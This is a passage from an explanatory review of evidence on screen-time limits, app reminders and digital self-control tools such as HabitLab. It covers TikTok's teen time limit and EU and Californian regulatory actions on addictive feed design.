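| More use | Spends longer on the restricted app | Time on that app, compared with a control group |
| Resistance | Evades or fights the restriction | Attempts to get round it, and the reasons for them |
| Displacement | Moves to another app, site or device | Time on everything the person uses |
| Abandonment | Removes the tool or stops using it | How long people keep the tool, and what they do afterwards |

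### Limits that work as an allowance

Jackie Silverman, Shalena Srna and Jordan Etkin, a marketing professor at Duke University, have tested whether a time limit can increase use. The latest version of their paper, *Can Time Limits Increase Time Spent?* (2024), analyses eleven online experiments. Nesi's *Are screen time limits backfiring?* describes the 2023 version, which had ten experiments, including some in a laboratory and one on people's own phones.

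In most of the experiments, people had five or six minutes to divide between something pleasant, such as browsing Pinterest, and something dull that paid, such as transcribing text. More than 3,000 adults took part. Researchers randomly chose who had a limit on the pleasant activity, and the limit was only a reminder that people could ignore.

Medical Xpress' *Want to spend less time online?* (2021) describes one of the early experiments, in which people had five minutes to play an arcade game called Bubble Shooter and then do paid transcription. Half knew that a reminder would appear after three minutes of play. This half played for about a minute and a half, roughly 30 seconds longer than the others. Since the average player stopped well before three minutes, most of the extra play probably came from expecting the reminder rather than seeing it.

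According to Nesi, limits usually increased the time people spent on the pleasant activity, even though this cost them money. Very low limits were the exception. In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned people to choose a limit of three to four minutes, choose a limit of 10 to 40 seconds, or have no limit. People with the very low limits spent less time on the activity than people with no limit.

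The researchers attribute this effect to budgeting. Someone who sets aside $10 a month for coffee may buy more coffee than before, because the money now seems to be there for that purpose. Etkin gives a similar example with time. Without a limit, 45 minutes on social media might seem too long, but with a 60-minute limit it can seem pretty good because it is under the limit. *Do Online Time Limits Limit Time Online?*, a summary from the Marketing Science Institute, describes this as a signal of "permission".

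Two of the experiments support this account. In one, people with a limit felt free to spend more time on Pinterest, and that feeling partly explained their extra browsing. In another, people judged additional browsing more favourably when it fell below their limit than when they had no limit. Etkin also suggests that people rely on the app to tell them when to stop, so they make less effort to track their time before the reminder arrives.

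In the study on people's own phones, nearly 300 adults used TikTok for two days, then set a limit with TikTok's own tool and used the app for two more. They reported their time from their phones' screen-time records. Only the 29% who chose the lowest limit available, 40 minutes a day, benefited. The most popular limit was 60 minutes, chosen by 45%, although most of them had been spending much less time than that.

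That result is consistent with budgeting but is weak evidence for it. Everyone set a limit, so there was no control group, and two days before and two days after the limit is a short time to measure something as variable as TikTok use. People who chose 40 minutes may also have been the most eager to cut back, and might have done so without a limit.

### From five minutes to a day

The short tasks had control groups but differed from ordinary scrolling in ways that probably matter. In the Bubble Shooter experiment, people without a limit played for about a minute, so a three-minute limit allowed about three times the usual play. This is like someone who scrolls for 40 minutes a day setting a two-hour limit. In the 2020 experiment by Allcott and his co-authors, by contrast, most people set limits tight enough to constrain them, and their use fell.

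Budgeting could produce both results. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a limit moves everyone's use a quarter of the way towards the limit. A 60-minute limit would then have these effects:

| Usual daily use | Use with a 60-minute limit | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 30 minutes | +10 |
| 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 0 |
| 180 minutes | 150 minutes | −30 |

A limit that helps heavy users backfires for light users. This difference would support the advice Nesi draws from the experiments, to set a limit below current use, even if the exact size of the limit's effect were different.

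The five-minute task also happens only once, and its participants don't have a habit of playing Bubble Shooter, regret last night's session or arrive wanting to play less. Asking them to set a reminder for the pleasant activity may have suggested that the researchers expected them to spend some time on it. The Danish Planning group tested generous limits more realistically. Those teenagers' sessions became longer on average, but their total use still fell by about a third, perhaps because the friction of a prompt at every opening outweighed any budgeting.

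In one of the short experiments, 51% of people thought the limit had made them spend less time on the pleasant activity, 40% thought it had made no difference and 8% thought it had made them spend more. Nesi counts the 8% as correct, because the limit increased the average time spent. Some of the others may also have been right, since an average increase doesn't mean that everyone's time increased, and nobody could know what they would have done without a limit. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust studies that only ask users whether a limit worked.

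### Reminders that make an app look better

A limit might also increase use by improving people's opinion of the company that offers it. *Efforts to Reduce TikTok Screen Time Often Increase Usage* (University of Mississippi, 2025) describes a study in which Christopher Newman and Emma Galvan used usage data to examine TikTok's built-in reminders and daily limits. People who were less sceptical of advertising opened TikTok more often and used it for longer. More sceptical people largely ignored the reminders, and their use didn't change significantly.

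Newman and Galvan call this the "digital detox paradox". They argue that less sceptical users saw TikTok as more authentic when it voluntarily encouraged breaks, and so used it more. Participants included college students, most of whom spent six to seven hours a day on social media apps.

The university's account omits the number of participants, the size of the increase, and whether the reminders were randomly assigned. The headline's claim that efforts to reduce use "often" increase it is broad for an effect found in one group of users. Galvan warns that children may be especially vulnerable because they are less sceptical of advertising than adults, but that is an inference from older participants.

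Even a real increase in use could be interpreted in more than one way. Reminders might lead people to use an app more and still leave them better off, as in the model by Kleinberg and his co-authors. Newman and Galvan's less sceptical users may have trusted TikTok to tell them when to stop, whether or not they had good reason to. The measures in the university's account cover how much people used the app, but not how long they had meant to stay.

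Newman suggests that people may do better with limits they impose on themselves. A direct test would give everyone the same limit and randomly vary whether it appeared to come from TikTok or from an independent app. Only TikTok's version should backfire if trust in TikTok causes the increase, whereas both versions should backfire if budgeting causes it.

### Reactance

Someone showing reactance objects to being told what to do, whereas the less sceptical TikTok users apparently liked the company for its reminders. In *I finally felt I had the tools to control these urges*, Lyngs, Lukoff and colleagues (2024) describe a person showing reactance as motivated to get round the restriction or otherwise rebel against it. They expect less reactance when people freely commit to a tool that serves their own goals than when an experimenter or an algorithm assigns it.

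The student in the earlier Oxford experiment said they sometimes stayed on Facebook out of spite, so that case is clear. Logs alone are much harder to interpret. Someone whose phone locks them out when they need to contact a friend at a station may override the block without wanting to rebel. Lyngs and colleagues note that lockouts can provoke strongly negative reactions in such unusual situations. The young adults who exceeded the limits Bradley and co-authors assigned may have forgotten about them or found them too hard.

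To isolate reactance, researchers would have to keep the restriction the same and vary only whether people chose it. Silverman, Srna and Etkin did something close to this. According to Nesi, their results held whether they suggested that people set a limit or imposed one. If reactance had caused the extra browsing, imposed limits should have increased it more. But their limits were reminders that didn't block access, so people had little to rebel against, and a hard block might get a different response.

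Reactance seems more likely to explain why some people dismiss or remove a tool than why a whole group's use goes up. The group's use did not go up in the Oxford experiment.

### Prompts that fade and users who leave

HabitLab, a browser extension from Stanford University, lets researchers study what happens as people get used to a measure. Users choose the sites they want to spend less time on, and HabitLab intervenes when they visit them. Its 27 interventions include hiding the Facebook feed, showing a timer, adding a ten-second wait and closing the page after 60 seconds unless the user asks for more time.

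Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein (2018), in *Rotating Online Behavior Change Interventions Increases Effectiveness But Also Increases Attrition*, tested whether varying the interventions would stop people from ignoring them. In March and April 2018, they studied 217 new HabitLab users who had found it for themselves. About 89% of visitors to its website were men. Each person alternated between blocks with the same intervention on every visit and equally long blocks with a randomly chosen intervention on each visit. Blocks lasted one to seven days. HabitLab logged active time on six sites, including Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and Twitter.

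With a fixed intervention, daily time on a site rose by an estimated 25% for each additional day people had seen the intervention. That growth can't continue for long, because from the model's baseline of 117 seconds, daily time would pass an hour after 16 days. The estimate also comes from only 124 observations, and its standard error implies a range of about 4% to 51%. The result is decent evidence that fixed interventions lose some of their effect, but not of how quickly they lose it.

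People spent about 96 seconds on a site on days with rotating interventions, compared with 146 seconds on days with a fixed one, a 34% reduction (plausible range about 4% to 55%). But people who began with rotation were also much more likely to stop using HabitLab. After seven days, 39% of them still had it, compared with 68% of those who began with a fixed intervention.

The people who left may have made rotation look more effective than it was. Suppose rotation cuts time spent by 50% for half the users and does nothing for the rest, for an average reduction of 25%. If everyone it didn't help uninstalls HabitLab, the data from the remaining users will show a reduction of 50%. Kovacs and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

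Even if the 34% is right, a fixed intervention could save more time across everyone who installs the tool. The experiment had no group without interventions, so the effect of a fixed one is unknown. The table shows two possibilities, based on the shares of users remaining after a week and the assumption that people who leave return to their normal use.

| If a fixed intervention cuts use by | Rotation cuts it by | Average saving, fixed | Average saving, rotating |
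|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 47% | 14% | 18% |
| 40% | 60% | 27% | 24% |

The two strategies are equally effective overall if a fixed intervention cuts use by about 31%. If it cuts use by more than that, keeping more users matters more than having a larger effect on those who stay.

A ten-week experiment also found that people stopped using HabitLab sooner when it used every default intervention than when it used one. The analysis covers only 91 people because most users had changed the settings. In a third experiment, with 93 people, the researchers added a short message that named each new intervention and explained that HabitLab would vary them. After a week, 79% of the people who saw this message still used HabitLab, compared with 44% of those who didn't. The message had no detectable effect on how much time people spent on the sites. Rotation therefore seems to have driven people away in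 good part because the changes surprised them, which is easy to fix.

Of the 751 people who ticked a reason when they removed HabitLab, 36% said its interventions were annoying and 33% said HabitLab didn't feel effective. Some wanted stronger measures and others wanted gentler ones. The researchers also found that the Facebook interventions people tolerated best, those that only displayed time spent, were among the least effective.

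Uninstalling a tool doesn't always mean it failed. One person removed theirs after learning that they spent less than 30 minutes a day on Facebook and concluding that they weren't addicted. A count of uninstalls doesn't distinguish this person from someone who gave up in irritation.

People can also abandon a measure without removing it. *Not Now, Ask Later* (2021) analysed logs from more than 8,000 HabitLab users, who typically began with demanding interventions and gradually switched to easier ones. Yet they expected to return to stricter ones soon.

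### Whether the time moves elsewhere

Some of the time people saved in the 2020 chronological-feed experiment went to TikTok and YouTube. Economists describe such shifts with a diversion ratio, the share of one service's lost time that goes to another. *Market Definition in the Attention Economy* estimates these ratios from an experiment that shut off Instagram or YouTube on people's Android phones, and also examines time that moved off the phone. Displacement isn't necessarily bad, because the time can go to activities very different from using the blocked app, such as cooking dinner.

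In *Conservation of Procrastination*, Kovacs, Gregory and colleagues (2019) used HabitLab to test whether the time people saved moved to other sites or devices. From July to December 2018, they studied 1,790 people with the browser extension and 782 with a new Android app. Each week, they randomly set HabitLab to intervene on either every visit to a chosen site or app or only a fifth of visits.

More frequent interventions reduced daily time on a targeted site by 8%, from 313 to 288 seconds. The paper's text also reports a 37% reduction in time on a targeted phone app, but the coefficient in its results table implies a reduction of only about 4%. The smaller figure is closer to the other phone results, so the 37% figure is a poor basis for claims about how well such interventions work.

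To study displacement, the researchers used the share of a person's visits, across all chosen sites or apps, that triggered an intervention. The table uses the paper's estimates for a typical user to compare a day when no visits triggered an intervention with a day when every visit did.

| Device | Time on targeted sites or apps | Time on all others |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | 2 to 3 minutes less | 9.5 minutes less |
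| Android phone | 3 to 6 minutes less | 6 minutes more (not significant) |

In the browser, people spent less time on sites they hadn't chosen to restrict. Kovacs and colleagues suggest this is because Facebook, Reddit and Twitter link to many other sites. Someone who leaves Facebook early won't come across a newspaper article there and spend ten minutes reading it. On phones, many apps open links inside the app, so the reading time counts towards that app.

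The researchers conclude that productivity tools cause little displacement. That is reasonable for the browser, but the phone results support it less well. Time on other phone apps rose by about 3.6%, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). Because people spent much more time on those apps than on the targeted ones, an increase of that size amounts to at least as many minutes as the interventions saved. The phone data are compatible both with no displacement and with all of the saved time moving to other apps.

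The test across devices was weaker still, because only 82 people used HabitLab on both their browser and their phone. When it intervened more often in the browser, time on targeted phone apps rose by an estimated 7% or so, with a plausible range from a 7% fall to a 22% rise. A 22% rise would be about 13 minutes a day, far more than the 2 to 3 minutes that the browser interventions saved on targeted sites. HabitLab also didn't log tablets or televisions. This is too little evidence to dismiss reports from students in the earlier Oxford experiment that a change on their laptops had affected how they used their phones.

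### How long the benefits last

Monge Roffarello and De Russis (2023), in *Achieving Digital Wellbeing Through Digital Self-Control Tools*, reviewed 62 papers on such tools published up to June 2021, 37 of which evaluated a working tool. They found that the tools had a "small to medium effect" on time spent on distracting devices, sites and apps, which by the usual convention means about 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations. Seven papers contributed to this estimate, according to a summary with the same title (Monge Roffarello, 2023).

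The experiments typically lasted about three weeks, rarely had a control group and drew heavily on young university students. Few kept measuring use after researchers removed the tool, so most couldn't show whether people had formed a new habit or only responded to the restriction. Most recorded use only on the device with the tool, so some of the pooled reduction could be use that moved to other devices.

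If few studies followed people for long, the tools' long-term effect is mostly unknown, and Monge Roffarello calls it underexplored. The claim in the paper's summary that the tools are not effective in the long term because they don't promote new habits therefore goes further than the evidence allows. Results also differ between experiments. Use stayed lower after Allcott's payments ended, but Okeke detected no lasting reduction after the vibrations stopped.

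The review covers only research that predates most of the one sec experiments. It also excludes parental controls and other restrictions that someone else imposes, so its average doesn't apply to limits parents set for their children.

### Letting students choose their tools

If people differ in what annoys them and what helps them, a single tool will suit only some of them. Lyngs and colleagues developed a workshop with the University of Oxford's counselling service that let students choose from several. Between March 2021 and November 2022, 280 students took part in online sessions of about 70 minutes. They wrote down what worried them about their use and what they wanted instead, then sorted 13 strategies, such as blocking websites, hiding recommendations, limiting notifications and turning the screen grey. Each student then committed to trying one or two.

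One or three months later, 146 students answered a follow-up survey. The median student had tried three strategies and still used two, and 95% still used at least one. Scores on a 12-item questionnaire about control over digital devices had risen by 0.93 standard deviations, a large effect. Students also estimated that they spent less time on their laptops, phones and tablets.

These results look much better than HabitLab's, but the figures need adjusting before they are compared because nearly half of the students didn't answer the follow-up. If none of those students had kept a strategy, the share still using one would be about 50% instead of 95%. If their scores hadn't changed either, the average improvement would be about half as large. Keeping a strategy could also mean leaving notifications switched off, which takes no effort, whereas HabitLab interrupted people repeatedly.

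The study had no control group. Students probably signed up when their use was bothering them most, so some would have improved anyway, as the control group did in the earlier Oxford experiment.

The workshop is more informative about what students wanted and how much their choices varied. In 66% of cases, their goals included using devices more intentionally and feeling in control, and 63% wanted to change their use of something besides their phone. Of those who answered the follow-up, 79% had tried strategies on more than one device, which might reduce how much use moves between a laptop and a phone. Most ended up with a combination of strategies that nobody else had. Students generally found it useful to block or hide distractions and to set timers for focused work, but they disagreed about grey screens and apps that reward people for staying off their phones.

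Lyngs and colleagues expect people to rebel less against a tool they chose freely. Their students' persistence fits that idea, but a simpler possible explanation is that the workshop attracted motivated people. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could randomly give half the students the tools they chose and the other half tools someone else picked.

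## What platforms' own tools and regulators' inquiries show

The experiments on prompts and limits relied on volunteers, often a few hundred or fewer. A platform can set a time limit for every teenager who uses it and count the minutes for all of them. TikTok did this in 2023, when it gave users under 18 a default limit of 60 minutes a day. The limit is soft, because teenagers who reach it see a prompt and can keep watching by entering a passcode that they have themselves.

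In TikTok's own tests, teenagers averaged about 108.5 minutes a day before they had the tool and about 107 minutes with it, a fall of 1.4%. This is the best-known figure for the tool's effect, and it comes from internal documents cited in the complaint that Kentucky's attorney general filed against TikTok in October 2024. The state had redacted those passages so poorly that Kentucky Public Radio could recover the text, which it reported with NPR.

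That average presumably includes teenagers who never reached the limit. If half of the teenagers in the average saw the prompt on a typical day, it reduced their use by about 3 minutes each, and if only a quarter did, by about 6. Either reduction would be small compared with the fall of roughly a third in the Danish Planning group. But the teenagers in that group had volunteered, had chosen their own limits, and saw a prompt every time they opened a linked app, whereas TikTok's prompt appears after an hour of viewing that day.

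The scale and the default setting make TikTok's figure valuable, but a party to a lawsuit chose which documents to cite. The news reports didn't make clear how many teenagers were in the tests, how long the tests ran or whether TikTok assigned the tool at random. TikTok replied that the complaint took outdated documents out of context. The company could settle the matter by publishing the full results.

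Companies also choose which figures to publish. When Instagram introduced its "Take a Break" reminders in December 2021, Meta said that more than 90% of the teenagers who had turned them on in early tests kept them on. That percentage leaves out everyone who never turned them on, so it could be correct even if only 2% of teenagers had done so. Adam Mosseri's testimony about the disappointing uptake of a time-management feature for teenagers suggests that the share who turned on the reminders may be low. Since 2024, Instagram has turned on a 60-minute reminder by default for teenagers. They no longer have to opt in, but TikTok's limit was also on by default and hardly changed how long people spent on the app.

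### The European Commission's case against TikTok and Meta

Outsiders rarely see records like these. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand them from the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act (DSA), and it has investigated both companies. It announced its preliminary view of TikTok on 6 February 2026 in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026).

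The Commission named infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and TikTok's highly personalised recommendations. It thought TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm users, and had disregarded signs of compulsive use such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. TikTok's time-management tools didn't seem to help people control their use, because they are easy to dismiss and add little friction. Parental controls might not work well either, since parents need time and skill to set them up. TikTok's main parental control, Family Pairing, lets parents set screen-time limits and block certain search terms (Euronews, 2026).

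Neither of the signs the Commission mentions measures a self-control problem directly. Time spent at night is probably the better of the two, since Ahmed and colleagues found slightly more regret after overnight and early-morning sessions.

On 10 July the Commission reached a similar view of Meta in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). It named the same features and made the same complaint about parental controls. It was blunter about the time-management tools, including those on by default for teenagers. It said people can easily dismiss these tools and that they "do not lead to a meaningful reduction" in use.

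The changes it wants are not quite the same:

| | TikTok | Instagram and Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite scroll | Disable "over time" | Disable by default |
| Autoplay | Named as a problem, but no specific change | Disable by default |
| Screen-time breaks | Effective ones, including at night | Effective ones |
| Recommendations | Adapt the system | Make the system less engagement-oriented |

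"Over time" could mean that TikTok should phase out infinite scroll, or that the scroll should stop once someone has been watching for a while. The second would be closer to a break reminder than to a feed with pages. "By default" is clearer and presumably means that Meta's users could turn both features back on. The Commission offers all of these as examples, so either company could propose something else.

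Both companies reject the findings. TikTok told Euronews that they gave a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction" of its platform, and said it would challenge them by every means available. Meta said the Commission had not accurately taken into account the steps Meta had taken to protect teenagers, according to a news report reposted by BHRRC (2026), a business and human rights organisation. In early November the TikTok finding was still preliminary. Meta can inspect the Commission's files and reply in writing before any decision. If the Commission confirms its views, it can fine each company up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

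### What the Commission has to prove

The Commission says it examined the companies' risk assessments and internal data, reviewed the scientific research and interviewed experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction. It has probably seen better evidence about built-in time limits than any academic, but almost none of that evidence is public. Verfassungsblog (2026), a website on constitutional law, pointed out in March that the Commission had so far published only a press release about the TikTok findings, not the findings themselves. "No meaningful reduction" might mean something like the 1.4% in Kentucky's complaint, or a fall of 10% that the Commission considers too small.

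Even a final decision against TikTok or Meta under the DSA wouldn't establish that infinite scroll keeps people on the app longer than they intend, or by how much. Article 34 requires large platforms to assess the risks of their design diligently, and Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). A company could breach Article 34 by never looking into a risk that later turned out to be minor.

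Some lawyers doubt that the Commission's case meets the legal standard. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the Meta finding contestable and suggests the decision makes more sense as strategy and symbolism.

### The challenge to viewing time

On 6 November 2026, the Commission issued a further preliminary finding against TikTok, this one about the ranking itself. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, it objects that the more someone interacts with one kind of video, the more of it TikTok recommends, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Officials called this the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations, according to Martin (2026) in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*.

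Chan (2026) reports in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* that the Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to users' stated preferences, stop relying on viewing time to choose videos, and make its controls easier to reach. It considers the existing "not interested" button ineffective at reducing how often harmful videos appear. TikTok called the findings fundamentally inaccurate and said it gives people direct control over what they see.

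Removing viewing time from the ranking sum might change less than one might expect. In the invented example of the friend's news and the insult to cyclists, removing it lowers the friend's score from 0.80 to 0.70 and the insult's from 1.25 to 0.85. The insult still ranks first because of its predicted replies. The effect could well be larger on TikTok, where people may watch video after video for minutes without tapping anything, so viewing time is a large part of the information the software has.

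This case is about which videos people see. A feed that stopped recommending sad videos to sad people would be an improvement even if people scrolled for just as long.

### The right to an unprofiled feed

EU users can already opt out of personalised ranking on very large platforms. Article 38 of the DSA requires these platforms to offer an option for each recommender system that doesn't use profiling, which roughly means predicting a person's interests from data about them. The law doesn't specify how that option should rank content. On a platform where people follow friends, it can be a chronological feed. TikTok's version, introduced in Europe in 2023, shows videos that are popular locally and around the world.

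TikTok's version is a little like the random feed in Kalra's experiment, but Kalra's users could not choose their feed. A right to switch affects only the people who use it, and in 2023 only about a quarter of Gauthier and colleagues' participants on X had chosen the chronological feed themselves.

A setting that lets users switch feeds is also of little use if it resets itself. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram keep an unprofiled feed once they had chosen it. Until then, both apps had returned to the profiled feed when users closed and reopened them. Someone using the chronological feed as a commitment device would have had to select it again at every visit. Meta said it would appeal.

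### Changing the default in California

SB 976, a California law passed in 2024, would bar platforms from showing minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The law defines this as a feed that selects or ranks posts using information about the user or their device. Posts from accounts the minor has asked to see are exempt, so a chronological feed is allowed. Parents would also get a time-limit setting, which is one hour a day by default. The law doesn't ban infinite scroll or autoplay.

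NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, has fought the law since 2024, and judges were still ruling on it in August 2026.

In the other big American case, a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and YouTube in March 2026 in a lawsuit by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. The damages verdict doesn't require either company to change its feed, such as by turning off autoplay, though the prospect of paying many similar plaintiffs might persuade them to.

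The verdict is weak evidence about users in general. The jury was deciding about one person, and civil juries in California need only nine of twelve jurors to agree that a claim is more likely true than not. The jury's conclusion could be right even if the same features had almost no effect on the average user, so the small average effects in the deactivation experiments don't show that it was wrong.

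### Two European proposals

The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would let users disable addictive features such as endless scrolling, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). If that is all it does about the feed, it is weaker than what the Commission is asking of Meta, because endless scrolling would stay on until the user turned it off.

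Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, argues that the proposal still leaves too much of the responsibility with users. The experiments partly support this. People with the simpler version of Compass hardly ever updated their preferences. But people who could switch YouTube's recommendations on and off in SwitchTube felt more in control, so a switch can be useful to those who find it. Where the platform puts it would probably matter a lot.

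The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, or roughly €30 per person in the EU. The figure covers the whole proposal, which also deals with subscriptions, video games and influencer marketing. It includes the value of lost time, which is hard to estimate because usage records don't show how much of the recorded time people wanted to spend.

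ITIF (2026), an American think tank, objects to the category of "addictive design". It says that nobody can diagnose social media addiction, that no clinical evidence shows these features cause it, and that defining them by "compulsive" or "excessive" use could make books and television count as addictive too. The first point is fair but does little to support the objection, because consumer law doesn't usually require a diagnosis. The objection to "excessive" is more serious, since a legal standard based on minutes alone would include people who are content with their use.

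The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on the proposal, and its rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. Fines could reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

The EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September, is stricter, though it isn't law yet either. Children aged 13 to 15 could use social media only through "mini accounts" created by their parents, and services would have to cap their screen time at an hour a day, according to *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* (Smalley, 2026). Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that these are the first two EU proposals to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

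If each service applied its own one-hour cap, a teenager with three apps could still scroll for three hours. A cap that teenagers couldn't bypass would also be quite different from TikTok's 60-minute prompt, which lets them continue by entering a passcode. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, a cap on everyone can lead platforms to make themselves less addictive, but that cap limits total time rather than time on each service.

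### Whether anyone has tested these changes

For most of these changes there is an experiment that comes close, but it usually measured something else or studied different people.

| Change | Who wants it | Closest test | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| No infinite scroll | Commission, for TikTok and Meta | Monge Roffarello and De Luca: "Load more" alone had no significant effect on sense of agency | Whether people leave sooner |
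| Autoplay off | Commission, for Meta | Same experiment: tapping to play raised sense of agency | Whether people leave sooner |
| Unprofiled default | SB 976, for minors | Guess and colleagues: 20% less time on Facebook, 10% less on Instagram. Kalra: 35% less on TipTop | Effect on teenagers, and how many would switch back |
| Effective breaks | Commission, for TikTok and Meta | Danish prompts: falls of about a third. TikTok's own prompt: 1.4% | Effect of a break that people can't dismiss |
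| Ranking without viewing time | Commission, for TikTok | Milli and colleagues simulated feeds based on stated preferences | Any effect on use |
| One hour a day at 13 to 15 | KIDS Act | Bradley and co-authors: most young adults ignored a 60-minute limit | Effect of an enforced cap |

Infinite scroll has the least evidence relative to how often regulators bring it up, with only one brief laboratory experiment on 20 people. The evidence on autoplay is slightly better because it has also been tested on Netflix. *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use* (Schaffner and colleagues, 2025) found that turning autoplay off shortened both sessions and daily viewing among 76 American subscribers. But an episode lasts much longer than a TikTok video, and its end is a natural place to stop. With short videos, people would have to decide every few seconds whether to continue, which might make them leave sooner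 or just irritate them into turning autoplay back on.

The experiments also fixed the setting, but users can change a default. Suppose turning autoplay off cut each person's use by 20%, but 60% of users turned it back on within a week. Average use would then be down by about 8%, or less if the people who turned it back on were those it had affected most. Only a platform can measure how many users change the setting back, and it could do so without recruiting volunteers.

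A default feed that doesn't use profiling has the best evidence behind it. But the Facebook and Instagram experiment studied adults during an election, and it didn't show whether they had regained control or just found the feed dull. Many teenagers use TikTok without following many people, so a feed limited to accounts they follow might be nearly empty, which would make the change close to a block.

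Regulators could learn much more if the changes came in stages. The Commission is asking Meta to alter infinite scroll, autoplay, breaks and recommendations, and if all of them change on the same day, nobody will be able to tell which one mattered. Meta could instead turn off autoplay for a random half of its European users a month before the rest, then do the same with infinite scroll, and ask a small sample of each group how long they had meant to stay.
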